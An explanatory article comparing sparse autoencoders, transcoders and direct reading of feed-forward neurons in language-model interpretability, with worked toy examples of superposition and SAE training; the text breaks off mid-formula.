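# Sparse autoencoders versus direct reading of feed-forward layers in language model interpretability

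## How a feed-forward layer computes, and why its neurons seemed unreadable

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs, in enough detail that a person could check the steps. Language models run on billions of learned numbers, too many to follow one by one, so researchers must first choose a larger unit to study. Much of the debate over which unit to use concerns the feed-forward layers of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Some researchers study the hidden units of these layers, called neurons, directly. Others train a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the layer's activity from a small number of learned features, and study those features instead.

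Learned features became the usual unit of analysis around 2023, when neurons had a reputation for being hard to interpret, though some researchers never stopped studying neurons. The choice is now open again. In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argued in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons can serve as units of analysis. Within three weeks, the pseudonymous critic inneratom-ai (2026) had repeated one of their measurements across 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. Both sides rely on the arithmetic of a single feed-forward layer, which is short enough to do by hand.

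### What the layer adds to the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or parts of words) and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. From there on, the layers work by addition. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use the name "residual stream" for the running total: the token's first vector plus everything that the layers so far have added to it. For one token, block number i of the transformer performs

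rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

where r is the residual stream, a is the output of an attention layer and m is the output of a feed-forward layer (many papers say "MLP"). Attention layers carry information from one token's position to another. The feed-forward layer processes each position separately. After the last block, the model multiplies the stream by an output matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score for coming next. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Layers have no other channel between them, so a feed-forward layer influences the prediction only through the vector m.

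Leaving aside constant offsets (biases), the layer computes that vector as

output = Σᵢ φ(x·kᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the vector that enters the layer, and the sum runs over the neurons. Each neuron has a key, kᵢ. The dot product x·kᵢ (the sum of the products of matching coordinates) is large when x points along the key. The function φ is a nonlinearity, in the simplest case ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation, and the neuron adds that multiple of its value vᵢ to the stream. Because vᵢ is the same vector on every text, only the multiple changes.

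In a toy example, the stream has two dimensions, φ is ReLU, and the layer has three neurons and no biases. The layer processes the input (1, 2) as follows.

| Neuron | Key | Value | Activation on (1, 2) | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 1 | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 2 | (0, 2) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 3 | (−3, 3) |

The output is the sum of the last column, (−1, 5). On the input (2, −2), the dot products for neurons 2 and 3 are −2 and 0, so only neuron 1 fires, and the output is (4, 0).

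*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) points out that this formula nearly matches that of an older network component, the key-value memory. Such a memory compares a query with every key, uses a softmax to turn the matches into weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted sum of the stored values. A feed-forward layer omits the softmax, so hundreds of neurons can fire at once without competing for a fixed total.

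The parallel suggests reading a neuron by finding which texts match its key and then how its value changes the prediction. Geva and colleagues tried this on a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons in each layer. One key in the first layer fired most strongly on text that ended in the word "substitutes", and one in the last layer fired on passages about television shows. To read a value, they multiplied it by the model's output matrix, as though it were the final state of the stream, and looked at which tokens scored highest. For one neuron in layer 15, the top token was "each", which was also the actual next word in 68% of the 50 texts that most strongly activated its key. By their count, feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, so this method would cover most of the model if it worked throughout those layers.

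### Gated layers and the two signs of a neuron

Most current models use a variant of this layer. Shazeer introduced it in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), and *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted it. The formula gains a factor:

output = Σᵢ φ(x·gᵢ) (x·uᵢ) vᵢ

Each neuron now has two input vectors, a gate gᵢ and a linear input uᵢ, which together replace the key. In the common SwiGLU form, φ is the Swish function, z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), a smoothed ReLU that dips slightly below zero when z is negative. The extra matrix adds parameters, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third to keep the comparison with the old layer fair.

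The linear input has no floor at zero, and this changes what a neuron can do. Suppose the gate's dot product is 2 and the linear input's is −3. Swish(2) is about 1.76, the activation is about −5.3, and the neuron adds its value vector backwards. If the two dot products are −2 and −3, the gate is nearly shut: Swish(−2) is about −0.24, and the activation comes to about +0.7. The same neuron can therefore push the stream in one direction on some texts and in the opposite direction on others, and whoever interprets it has two signs to explain. (Recent writing on the subject calls them the neuron's two poles.)

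The signs can mislead. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) examined a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, an open model. The neuron's value points towards the token "again", while its gate and linear input vectors both point away from it. Because the two input vectors are so alike, Gerstner and Schütze expected their dot products to have the same sign most of the time, which would make most activations positive. But 67.7% of the activations had a positive gate and a negative linear input. These came mostly before adverbs such as "meanwhile" or "instead", which have no obvious link to "again". The link appeared in the 17% of cases where both dot products were negative. In those cases, the neuron often fired on a word like "once", when "again" was a likely next token, and raised the score of "again" further. Tools for ungated layers, which record only the largest activations, would have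 missed this.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes another case, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" only when its activation is negative. The direction that promotes "John" is therefore the reverse of the neuron's value vector. The layer's output is still a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a number that depends on the input.

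### Why the neuron axes are special

The coordinates of a vector depend on a choice of axes, and for the residual stream that choice is arbitrary. If the same rotation were applied to every vector in the model that touches the stream, including all the keys and values of every layer, the coordinates would change but every dot product, activation and prediction would stay the same. So nothing singles out an individual coordinate of the stream as meaningful on its own. The same is true of the coordinates of a feed-forward layer's output, which is added directly to the stream.

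The activations inside the layer behave differently, because φ acts on each of them separately. If two neurons have dot products (1, −1), ReLU gives (1, 0). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees before applying ReLU, the pair becomes (1.41, 0), ReLU leaves it unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ, so rotating the neuron axes changes what the layer computes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such axes a privileged basis and typically reserves the word "neuron" for them.

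A privileged basis makes meaningful directions somewhat more likely to line up with the neurons, but does not guarantee it. A fair test of neurons should therefore use their activations. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that some earlier studies instead compared learned features with the coordinates of the layer's output, whose axes are arbitrary.

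### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

Most of the argument depends on what "feature" means, and the word has no generally accepted definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three in their 2022 paper. The first, any function of the input, would count "cat plus car" as much as "cat". The second, any property that people understand, would leave out properties that a model may well use but people have not discovered yet. They leaned towards the third, a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admitted that this is slightly circular. In practice, researchers call any candidate unit of meaning a feature, and then assess how good a candidate it is.

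Most of the dispute over how to read feed-forward layers arises because many neurons seem to be polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several apparently unrelated things. The best-known example, which Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is a neuron in an image model that responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The problem looked worse in language models. Elhage and colleagues thought that neurons in these models rarely corresponded to clean features.

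The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. The smallest interesting case has three features, A, B and C, in a space of two dimensions. Three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles, but they can stand 120 degrees apart:

```
    B
     \
      \
       o------ A
      /
     /
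    C
```

A set of features can be stored as the sum of their vectors. Taking the dot product of this sum with one feature's vector and applying ReLU tests whether that feature is present.

| Features present | Stored vector | Dot products with A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

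A feature that appears alone is recovered perfectly, since ReLU removes the negative traces it leaves on the other two. When two features appear together, each is recovered at half strength, and when all three appear, the arrows cancel and nothing is recovered. This corruption of one feature by another is called interference, and how much it matters depends on how often features coincide. If each feature is present on one token in twenty, independently of the others, then A appears with another feature only about one time in ten, and the scheme fits a third feature into the plane with modest interference. If each is present on half of all tokens, that rises to three times in four, and the scheme is unworkable.

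Elhage and colleagues tested whether such arrangements emerge in training. They trained small networks to compress a list of synthetic features into fewer dimensions and then recover it through a ReLU. One setup had five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five, as a pentagon. A network without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions, because without it even negative interference increases the error.

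*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which uses the same kind of toy network, states that the vectors of the represented features can all be at right angles when there are no more features than dimensions, and that some must overlap when there are more. The overlap can be slight in high-dimensional spaces, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in n dimensions grows exponentially with n. A real layer with thousands of neurons could in principle hold a great many features this way. This doesn't establish that real layers do so, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over from their small networks.

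Superposition would make polysemantic neurons unavoidable. If the two axes of the triangle picture are neurons, the horizontal one changes with all three features and the vertical one with two. But polysemantic neurons don't imply superposition. In the toy layer above, if the first input coordinate stands for cat faces and the second for car fronts, neuron 3, whose key is (1, 1), fires for either. It is polysemantic even though the layer has three neurons for only two features. A neuron may mix features because the mixture is useful to later layers, or for some other reason. Cammarata now disputes that superposition explains the polysemantic neurons in the image model that made the idea popular.

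By the early 2020s, the evidence against interpreting individual neurons looked strong. Shone and Dunlap list three observations behind the move away from neurons. Neurons fired on unrelated inputs, and automated descriptions of them (written by a language model and tested by how well they predict the neuron's activity) often fitted poorly. Representations seemed to change from layer to layer, so what researchers learned about one layer might not help with the next. And some operations, such as recalling a fact, seemed to involve many neurons at once. Researchers who thought superposition was the cause also had a possible remedy. Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, shows that one can often recover a long list of numbers from a much shorter one if most entries of the long list are zero. If features are rare enough, it should be possible to find their directions and unmix them.

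### Measuring what a decomposition keeps

To judge an unmixing, researchers compare the original activity with what the proposed pieces add up to. Write y for the original vector on some token and ŷ for the rebuilt one. The difference y − ŷ is the reconstruction error, and the usual summary is its squared length, averaged over many tokens. That number means little without a scale, so papers tend to report explained variance:

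explained variance = 1 − Σ‖y − ŷ‖² / Σ‖y − ȳ‖²

Both sums run over tokens, and ȳ is the average of y. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a method that always returns ȳ scores 0.

Any decomposition can reach a high score if it uses enough pieces, so researchers also report L0, the average number of units active on a token. In the ReLU model that Geva and colleagues studied, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons, an L0 of about 400 to 2,000. In a gated layer that uses Swish, nearly every neuron counts as active on every token, even if only faintly, because Swish almost never returns exactly zero. Researchers therefore keep only the k strongest activations on each token, set the rest to zero, and test how much is preserved.

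The toy layer illustrates the trade-off. For the inputs (1, 2), (2, −1) and (2, −2), its outputs are (−1, 5), (3, 1) and (4, 0). The average output is (2, 2), and the outputs' squared distances from that average add up to 28.

| Neurons kept on each input | L0 | Total squared error | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Strongest two | 1.67 | 4 | 0.86 |
| Strongest one | 1 | 10 | 0.64 |

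With all its neurons in place, the layer scores 1 only because the calculation compares the layer with itself. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025), which puts neurons and learned features through the same tests, notes that a method that uses the original layer gets the perfect score automatically.

A sparse autoencoder has to earn its score. It takes an activation vector y, often the layer's output, and rebuilds it as

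ŷ = Σⱼ ReLU(y·eⱼ + cⱼ) dⱼ + b

where each learned feature j has a direction eⱼ that detects it, a threshold cⱼ and a direction dⱼ that it contributes, and b is a constant vector. A transcoder, its close relative, takes the layer's input x instead and predicts the output y. As Ye and colleagues observe, the equation has the same shape as the feed-forward layer's own, with detectors in the place of keys and contributions in the place of values. The difference is in where the numbers come from. The language model learned its keys and values in order to predict text. Researchers fit the autoencoder afterwards, with one pressure towards low reconstruction error and another towards few active features, and they choose how many features it may have, commonly tens of thousands for one layer.

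Reading a feed-forward layer's neurons directly requires no second training run and leaves no reconstruction error, but the neurons may mix several concepts, and a great many are active at once. Training a second model to reconstruct the layer's activity can supply sparser units that may be easier to name. But the reconstruction leaves out some of the activity, and the units may belong to the second model rather than to the layer.

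## The case for learned dictionaries

Researchers who train dictionaries start from the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a feed-forward layer represents more features than it has neurons. If so, no selection of neurons will pick out every feature, and researchers have to search for the features' directions instead. The best-known version of this argument is in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They studied a small language model with only one feed-forward layer and found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

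Another remedy would be to build language models whose neurons are monosemantic, meaning that each responds to one thing. Bricken and colleagues tried this, and even trained models in which only one neuron fires at a time. Those models had no superposition, but their neurons were still polysemantic. This happens because a polysemantic neuron can improve a model's predictions. Suppose a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and there are four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only in A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the right token) is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training on next-token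 prediction therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. Bricken and colleagues concluded that no change of architecture would make a language model's neurons fully monosemantic.

Since polysemantic neurons are weak evidence of superposition, the case for dictionaries depends heavily on the properties of the trained features. Bricken and colleagues wanted to identify when each feature is active and how it affects later computation, and they wanted the features together to account for much of the layer's effect. They took no position on whether models are really composed of features or features are just a convenient description.

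### Training a sparse autoencoder, step by step

An SAE learns from recordings of the language model's activity. Bricken and colleagues ran their model over 40 million passages, recorded the layer's 512 activations as a vector at 250 tokens in each, and shuffled the vectors. They trained on about 8 billion of them. For each vector y, an encoder computes y·eⱼ + cⱼ for every learned feature and applies a ReLU to get the feature's activation fⱼ. These activations form the sparse code, and most of them are zero if training has gone well. A decoder then multiplies each contribution vector dⱼ by fⱼ and adds the results to b to get the rebuilt vector ŷ.

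The training procedure then adjusts all the directions and constants slightly to reduce

loss = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, an L1 penalty, is the sum of all the learned features' activations multiplied by λ, a number the researchers choose. They also fix the length of every contribution vector at one, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the vectors to compensate.

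In a toy example, a layer has two neurons but three features that never occur together. The first produces the activations (2, 0), the second (0, 2) and the third (4, 3). An SAE can separate them with the contribution vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), the detecting directions (1, −4/3), (−3/4, 1) and (1, 1), and the threshold terms 0, 0 and −2.

| Activations y | Encoder results | Sparse code | Rebuilt vector |
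|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2, −1.5, 0 | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) |
| (0, 2) | −2.67, 2, 0 | 0, 2, 0 | (0, 2) |
| (4, 3) | 0, 0, 5 | 0, 0, 5 | (4, 3) |

Each neuron here is polysemantic because it fires for two of the three features, while each learned feature fires for only one. The reconstruction is perfect.

The error term alone would not lead training to this solution, because the code (4, 3, 0), which copies the two neurons, also rebuilds (4, 3) exactly. With the penalty, the single feature gives a lower loss for any λ above zero, because its activation is 5 and the copied activations sum to 7. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, make the general point that without a sparsity term an SAE could reproduce its input without separating anything.

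The L1 penalty grows with a feature's strength, so the SAE minimises its loss by recording every feature as slightly weaker than it is. With λ at 1, the best activation for the third feature in the example is 4.5, which rebuilds (3.6, 2.7). Later designs avoid this by separating which features are active from how strong they are. A top-k SAE keeps the k largest entries of the code and sets the rest to zero, which fixes L0 in advance and makes a penalty unnecessary. A JumpReLU SAE learns a cutoff for each feature, leaves activations above it unchanged, and penalises the number of active features instead of their total strength. This number can vary from token to token.

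McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) chose JumpReLU for *Gemma Scope 2* because it gave a slightly better trade-off between sparsity and error than the alternatives. Their penalty grows as the number of active features moves away from a chosen target. For a few of their SAEs, they added a short final round of training with an extra loss term that measures how much the language model's predictions change when the rebuilt activity replaces the original. That term rewards features that affect the model's output, whereas squared error treats all activity of the same size as equally important.

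Bricken and colleagues tried several ways of finding sparse codes that are more powerful than an autoencoder. They settled on the autoencoder partly because it scales to billions of examples, and partly because they worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features from the activations that the language model itself cannot read. An SAE has nearly the same form as a feed-forward layer, so a layer could plausibly detect the features that an SAE can.

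### Neuron activations, layer output or residual stream

Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on neuron activations. Other researchers train on the layer's output, or on the residual stream after the layer has added its output. Each choice produces a dictionary of something different, so a comparison with neurons can go wrong if it ignores what the SAE was trained on.

Training an SAE on neuron activations gives the most direct comparison between neurons and learned features, because both then describe the same vector. In Bricken and colleagues' model, however, 512 neurons wrote to a residual stream with 128 dimensions, so at least 384 independent directions in activation space added nothing to the stream. An SAE's error term counts activity in those directions the same as activity in any other.

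An SAE trained on the layer's output doesn't have this problem. Ye and colleagues used SAEs of this type, with an L0 close to 100, to compare learned features with the neurons of Gemma 2 models. However, such an SAE describes only the layer's output. It leaves out how the layer computed that output from its input, which the neurons' keys do show.

A dictionary for the residual stream can help show what a model represents at a given depth. But the stream mixes the contributions of many layers, so the dictionary reveals little about how any one feed-forward layer works.

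Scores from different sites are also hard to compare. McDougall and colleagues found that their SAEs left roughly the same share of variance unexplained at all the sites they trained on. But replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction harmed the model's predictions more than replacing a feed-forward or attention output did. This is probably because an error in the stream affects the running total of all the layers' contributions so far, while an error in one layer's output leaves the other layers' contributions intact.

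### Transcoders and other methods

SAE features are awkward for tracing circuits. As Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda pointed out in 2024, a typical feature combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. To work out how a feature in one layer produces a feature in a later one, a researcher has to go through all those neurons, and the result may hold only for the text being studied.

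A transcoder avoids this by standing in for the layer itself. Its loss measures how far its prediction ŷ(x) is from the layer's actual output m(x):

loss = ‖m(x) − ŷ(x)‖² + sparsity penalty

The calculation no longer involves the original keys, nonlinearity or values. If researchers also hold the attention patterns and the model's internal rescaling fixed, one feature's direct effect on the input of a later feature is proportional to its activation, so the connection between the two has a definite strength. McDougall and colleagues also trained "skip" transcoders, which add a learned matrix times x to the prediction. The matrix models the linear part of the layer's behaviour, so learned features don't have to, and the error at a given L0 falls.

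Cross-layer transcoders extend the idea to the whole stack of layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a version trained at Anthropic, in which each learned feature reads the residual stream at one layer but has a separate contribution vector for that layer and for every later one. The prediction for layer ℓ's output is the sum of the contributions of features from all layers up to ℓ, and the loss sums the errors over all layers. This shortens explanations. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven steps in which one Copenhagen feature activated the next, while the cross-layer version needed only Copenhagen features in the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model does build up the signal in stages, the shorter explanation leaves that out.

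Two other methods have no encoder of this kind. One is semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation, which Shafran and colleagues applied to feed-forward layers in 2025. It puts neuron activations in a matrix A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and looks for two smaller matrices Z and Y such that A ≈ ZY. Each column of Z is a pattern of neurons that tend to act together, and Y records how strongly each pattern is present on each token. Z can have negative entries, but Y can't.

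Braun and colleagues and Bushnaq and colleagues developed parameter decomposition in two 2025 papers. The method splits up a model's weights instead of its activations. It trains a set of parts to sum to the original weights, with as few of them as possible needed for any given input. To the extent that the parts do sum to the original weights, using all of them together computes what the original model computes. Researchers can introduce error when they switch off the parts that an input supposedly doesn't need.

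| Method | Starts from | Must rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Activity at one site | The same activity |
| Transcoder | A feed-forward layer's input | The layer's output |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The inputs of all feed-forward layers | The outputs of all feed-forward layers |
| Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation | Neuron activations on many tokens | The same activations |
| Parameter decomposition | The model's weights | The weights, as a sum of parts |

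Low error therefore means something different in each row. An SAE with zero error has only reproduced the vector it was given, while a transcoder has to compute the output from the input on its own.

### The evidence from a one-layer model

A human rating did the most to turn researchers away from neurons. Adam Jermyn, a co-author of *Towards Monosemanticity*, scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. Jermyn interpreted each one and gave up to 3 points for confidence in the interpretation, up to 5 for how well the strongly activating tokens fitted it, up to 3 for how well it matched the next tokens that the unit promoted, and up to 3 for how specific it was, for a maximum of 14. The examples came from the full range of activation strengths, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning when only their strongest activations are shown. The median neuron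 scored 0, meaning Jermyn could not even guess what it represented. The median for the features, scored separately at each level of activation, was 12.

The gap is very large, but one person gave all the scores, and all the neurons came from one 512-neuron layer. A model that small may have to fit more into each neuron than a large one does, so the rating is weak evidence of how a modern model's neurons would score.

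Features also did better than neurons in a larger automated test. Anthropic's model Claude wrote a description of each feature and neuron, then used it to judge which tokens that feature or neuron would promote. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude also predicted the activations of features significantly better than those of neurons.

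The case studies are perhaps more persuasive, because they show features that a search through the neurons would have missed. One learned feature responded to Arabic script, which made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Bricken and colleagues looked for an equivalent neuron, but found only one with any Arabic among its top 20 examples, and only one of those examples was Arabic. The neuron whose activity best matched the feature's responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

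The Arabic feature also raised the scores of tokens that make up Arabic characters when it was active, and removing it made the language model worse at predicting Arabic text. The SAE was trained only on the activations, with no information about their effect on the output, so these results were an independent check that the language model was using the feature.

Features were also more consistent than neurons from one model to another. Bricken and colleagues trained a second language model that differed from the first only in its random starting point and the randomness of training, then trained a separate dictionary for it. The median feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the other model, against 0.46 for neurons. In a comment published with the paper, Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, reported replicating the main results on another one-layer model. About 4% of the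 features in that model were well explained by one neuron, another 4% by two to ten neurons, and the remaining 92% were spread over many.

The evidence is weakest on how much of the layer the features captured. Replacing the activations with the reconstruction from 4,096 features preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to predicting text, and a dictionary of 131,072 features preserved 94.5%. Both figures are relative to a model with the layer removed. Bricken and colleagues considered this a bad baseline that probably inflates the percentages, and they mention reaching similar figures by training a new model with a small feed-forward layer.

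Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) were working on the same idea. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, they also saw superposition as a possible cause of polysemantic neurons and SAEs as a way around it. According to Bricken and colleagues, this group's experiments on a six-layer model also found learned features to be substantially more interpretable than neurons.

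### Larger models and thresholded neurons

At first, it was unclear whether the method would work on models people actually use. Bricken and colleagues estimated that an SAE with 100 learned features per neuron would need about 20 billion parameters for a single layer of 10,000 neurons, and that training it might cost more than training the language model had. Researchers trained SAEs on such models anyway, usually with fewer features per neuron. The timeline in Shu and colleagues' survey includes SAEs from 2024 for GPT-4 and Claude 3.

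Ameisen and colleagues then used cross-layer transcoders to replace all the feed-forward layers at once in an 18-layer research model and in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

| Language model | Learned features in largest dictionary | Normalised reconstruction error | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | 10 million | about 11.5% | 88 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 21.7% | 235 |

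With the largest dictionary, the replacement model for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test excluded the easiest cases by using only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence.

The same paper contains the most direct argument against simply using neurons. Ameisen and colleagues set every neuron with an activation below a cutoff to zero, using a range of cutoffs, and compared the remaining neurons with ordinary and cross-layer transcoders. Both kinds of transcoder had substantially lower error for the same number of active units and did substantially better on two automated measures of interpretability.

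The transcoders' advantage in error is not very surprising, because they were trained for low error at low L0 and the neurons were not trained for anything comparable. Their advantage in interpretability means more, since the training loss doesn't include an interpretability score. Still, the cutoff was a crude way to choose neurons. It ignored the length of a neuron's value vector, so it could keep a neuron that adds very little and drop one that adds a lot. In a gated layer, the same rule would also drop strongly negative activations, which can matter as much as positive ones. A better selection rule might close some of the gap. Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons become more interpretable the more strongly they fire, and wrote that their circuit-tracing method could still give useful insights with neurons in place of transcoder features.

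### The dictionaries now available

Few researchers still have to train their own dictionaries. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, which covers the whole Gemma 3 family of open models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It includes transcoders for every layer, as well as SAEs for each layer's attention output, feed-forward output and residual stream. The dictionaries have about 16,000 to a million learned features and an L0 of about 10 to 150. Cross-layer transcoders are available only for the two smallest models, partly because their parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers.

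The main releases of 2026 vary in how well they cover feed-forward layers. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the team behind the Qwen models, provides SAEs for all layers of seven models, with up to about 128,000 features each, but only for the residual stream. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, also trained SAEs on the feed-forward outputs of two smaller Qwen3 models and promised to release the weights within months. The Qwen3 transcoders used in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 features per layer. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), which argues that many transcoder features are close copies of neurons, lists public transcoders for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models and adds some of its own.

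In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the DeepMind team that built the suite says it has given basic research on SAEs a lower priority, though it still expects the dictionaries to be useful to others.

### Feature splitting and absorption

Defenders of learned dictionaries accept that the features are often too broad or too narrow. In feature splitting, for example, one feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Bricken and colleagues saw this with base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. Their dictionary of 512 features had one feature for base64. The dictionary of 4,096 had three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for strings that decode to ordinary text. The dictionary of 16,384 had many more base64 features. One of their largest dictionaries had over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts.

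Bricken and colleagues did not see this as simply a fault, because they thought a model may really have tight clusters of similar features. A small dictionary would then summarize what a larger one shows in detail. They also had reason to think some of the narrow features are real. A model that represented "the" and "physics" separately could only add the scores for words that follow "the" to the scores for words that occur in physics. A dedicated feature for "the" in physics would let the model predict the next word more precisely.

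Splitting can leave researchers without the feature they want. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no learned feature that was active on all of them. Features in larger dictionaries covered fewer of the prompts. Their workaround is to group related features by hand, which takes a lot of work and probably loses information.

Feature absorption is harder to notice because the affected feature still looks reasonable. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities that fires for every city except New York and Los Angeles. The sparsity penalty can cause this. If a dictionary has one feature for US cities and another for New York, text about New York should activate both. But if the New York feature's contribution vector already includes the US-city direction, that feature alone rebuilds the same activity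 as the two together, which lowers the loss. The general feature then stops firing on New York, and anyone using it to detect US cities would miss the largest one.

In the toy SAE above, the penalty that makes the method work also causes this defect. The penalty favoured a single diagonal feature for the activations (4, 3), which was correct because one feature had produced them. If two independent features had produced (4, 0) and (0, 3) on the same token, the activations would still sum to (4, 3), and the penalty would still favour the diagonal feature. SAEs in toy models combine independent features in this way, and McDougall and colleagues list as an open problem whether SAEs for real models do too.

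Larger dictionaries don't necessarily help. He et al. found that, for attention outputs, SAEs with about 65,000 features preserved the model's performance less reliably than SAEs with about 16,000 at the same L0, and they suggest that splitting and absorption may be the cause. DeepMind trained Gemma Scope 2 with a method called Matryoshka, which requires the first part of the dictionary to give a usable reconstruction without the rest. This encourages the early features to stay general, and earlier work had found that it reduces absorption. McDougall et al. still list splitting as an unsolved problem and ask whether Matryoshka training resolves it.

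## The case for reading the layer's own neurons

Splitting and absorption are side effects of training a dictionary, and researchers who study neurons avoid them by not training one. A feed-forward layer already divides its output into parts, one for each neuron, and these researchers start from those parts. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, recalls that the field began this way and turned to dictionaries because networks looked like knots that had to be untied first. He concedes that if they are knots, there may be no alternative. The case for neurons therefore depends on evidence that neurons are less tangled than they seemed.

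### Which texts make a neuron fire

Some of that evidence predates the shift to dictionary learning. In their 2020 study of a 16-layer model, Geva and colleagues picked 10 keys at random from each layer, 160 in all. For each key, they recorded the corresponding neuron's activation after every word of the model's training text, which came from Wikipedia. They then asked a graduate student in language processing to look for patterns shared by at least three of the 25 passages with the highest activations.

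The annotators found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. The patterns covered 65% to 80% of the passages. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, such as a shared last word. In layers 10 to 16, more patterns concerned topic or meaning, and deleting the last word of a passage changed the activation less.

The full annotation for one neuron, number 895 in layer 5, shows what this kind of reading involves.

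| Annotator's label | Passages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ends with "press" | 18 | "It requires players to press" |
| Ends with "press" and concerns news | 3 | "Groening told the press" |
| Concerns news | 1 | "Hard to go back to the game after that news" |
| No pattern | 3 | "Leto switched" |

This neuron fires for players who press buttons, for journalists and for a wrestling move called the Gorilla press, which share little except a spelling. If a shared spelling counts as a single property, the neuron clearly responds to one property, with a few exceptions. Otherwise, it is polysemantic. The labels are also rough, since several of the 18 passages in the first row, including "At post-game press", are plainly about journalists.

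These results look very different from the blind rating by Bricken and colleagues, in which the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. The two studies used different models, and they also selected examples differently. Geva and colleagues showed their annotators only the strongest activations, while Bricken and colleagues sampled the full range. So the 2020 study is good evidence that people can interpret a neuron's strongest activations, but it provides little evidence about the rest.

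### What a neuron adds to the prediction

Geva and colleagues also tested how often neurons' values predict the next word. They compared the word that each neuron's value most promoted with the word that came next in the passage that most activated its key. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. The match rate rose from layer 11, reaching 3.5%. That is low, but a random guess from the model's vocabulary would match 0.0004% of the time. Some neurons did far better. The value of one neuron in layer 15 predicted "part", which was the next word in 92% of the 50 passages that most activated its key, including one that began "Comet served only briefly with the fleet, owing in large".

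An exact match is a harsh test, because a neuron might promote a whole group of related words. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, looked for such groups. Their method follows from how the model turns scores into probabilities. If a neuron has activation a and value v, it multiplies the probability of each token w by

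exp(a v·e_w)

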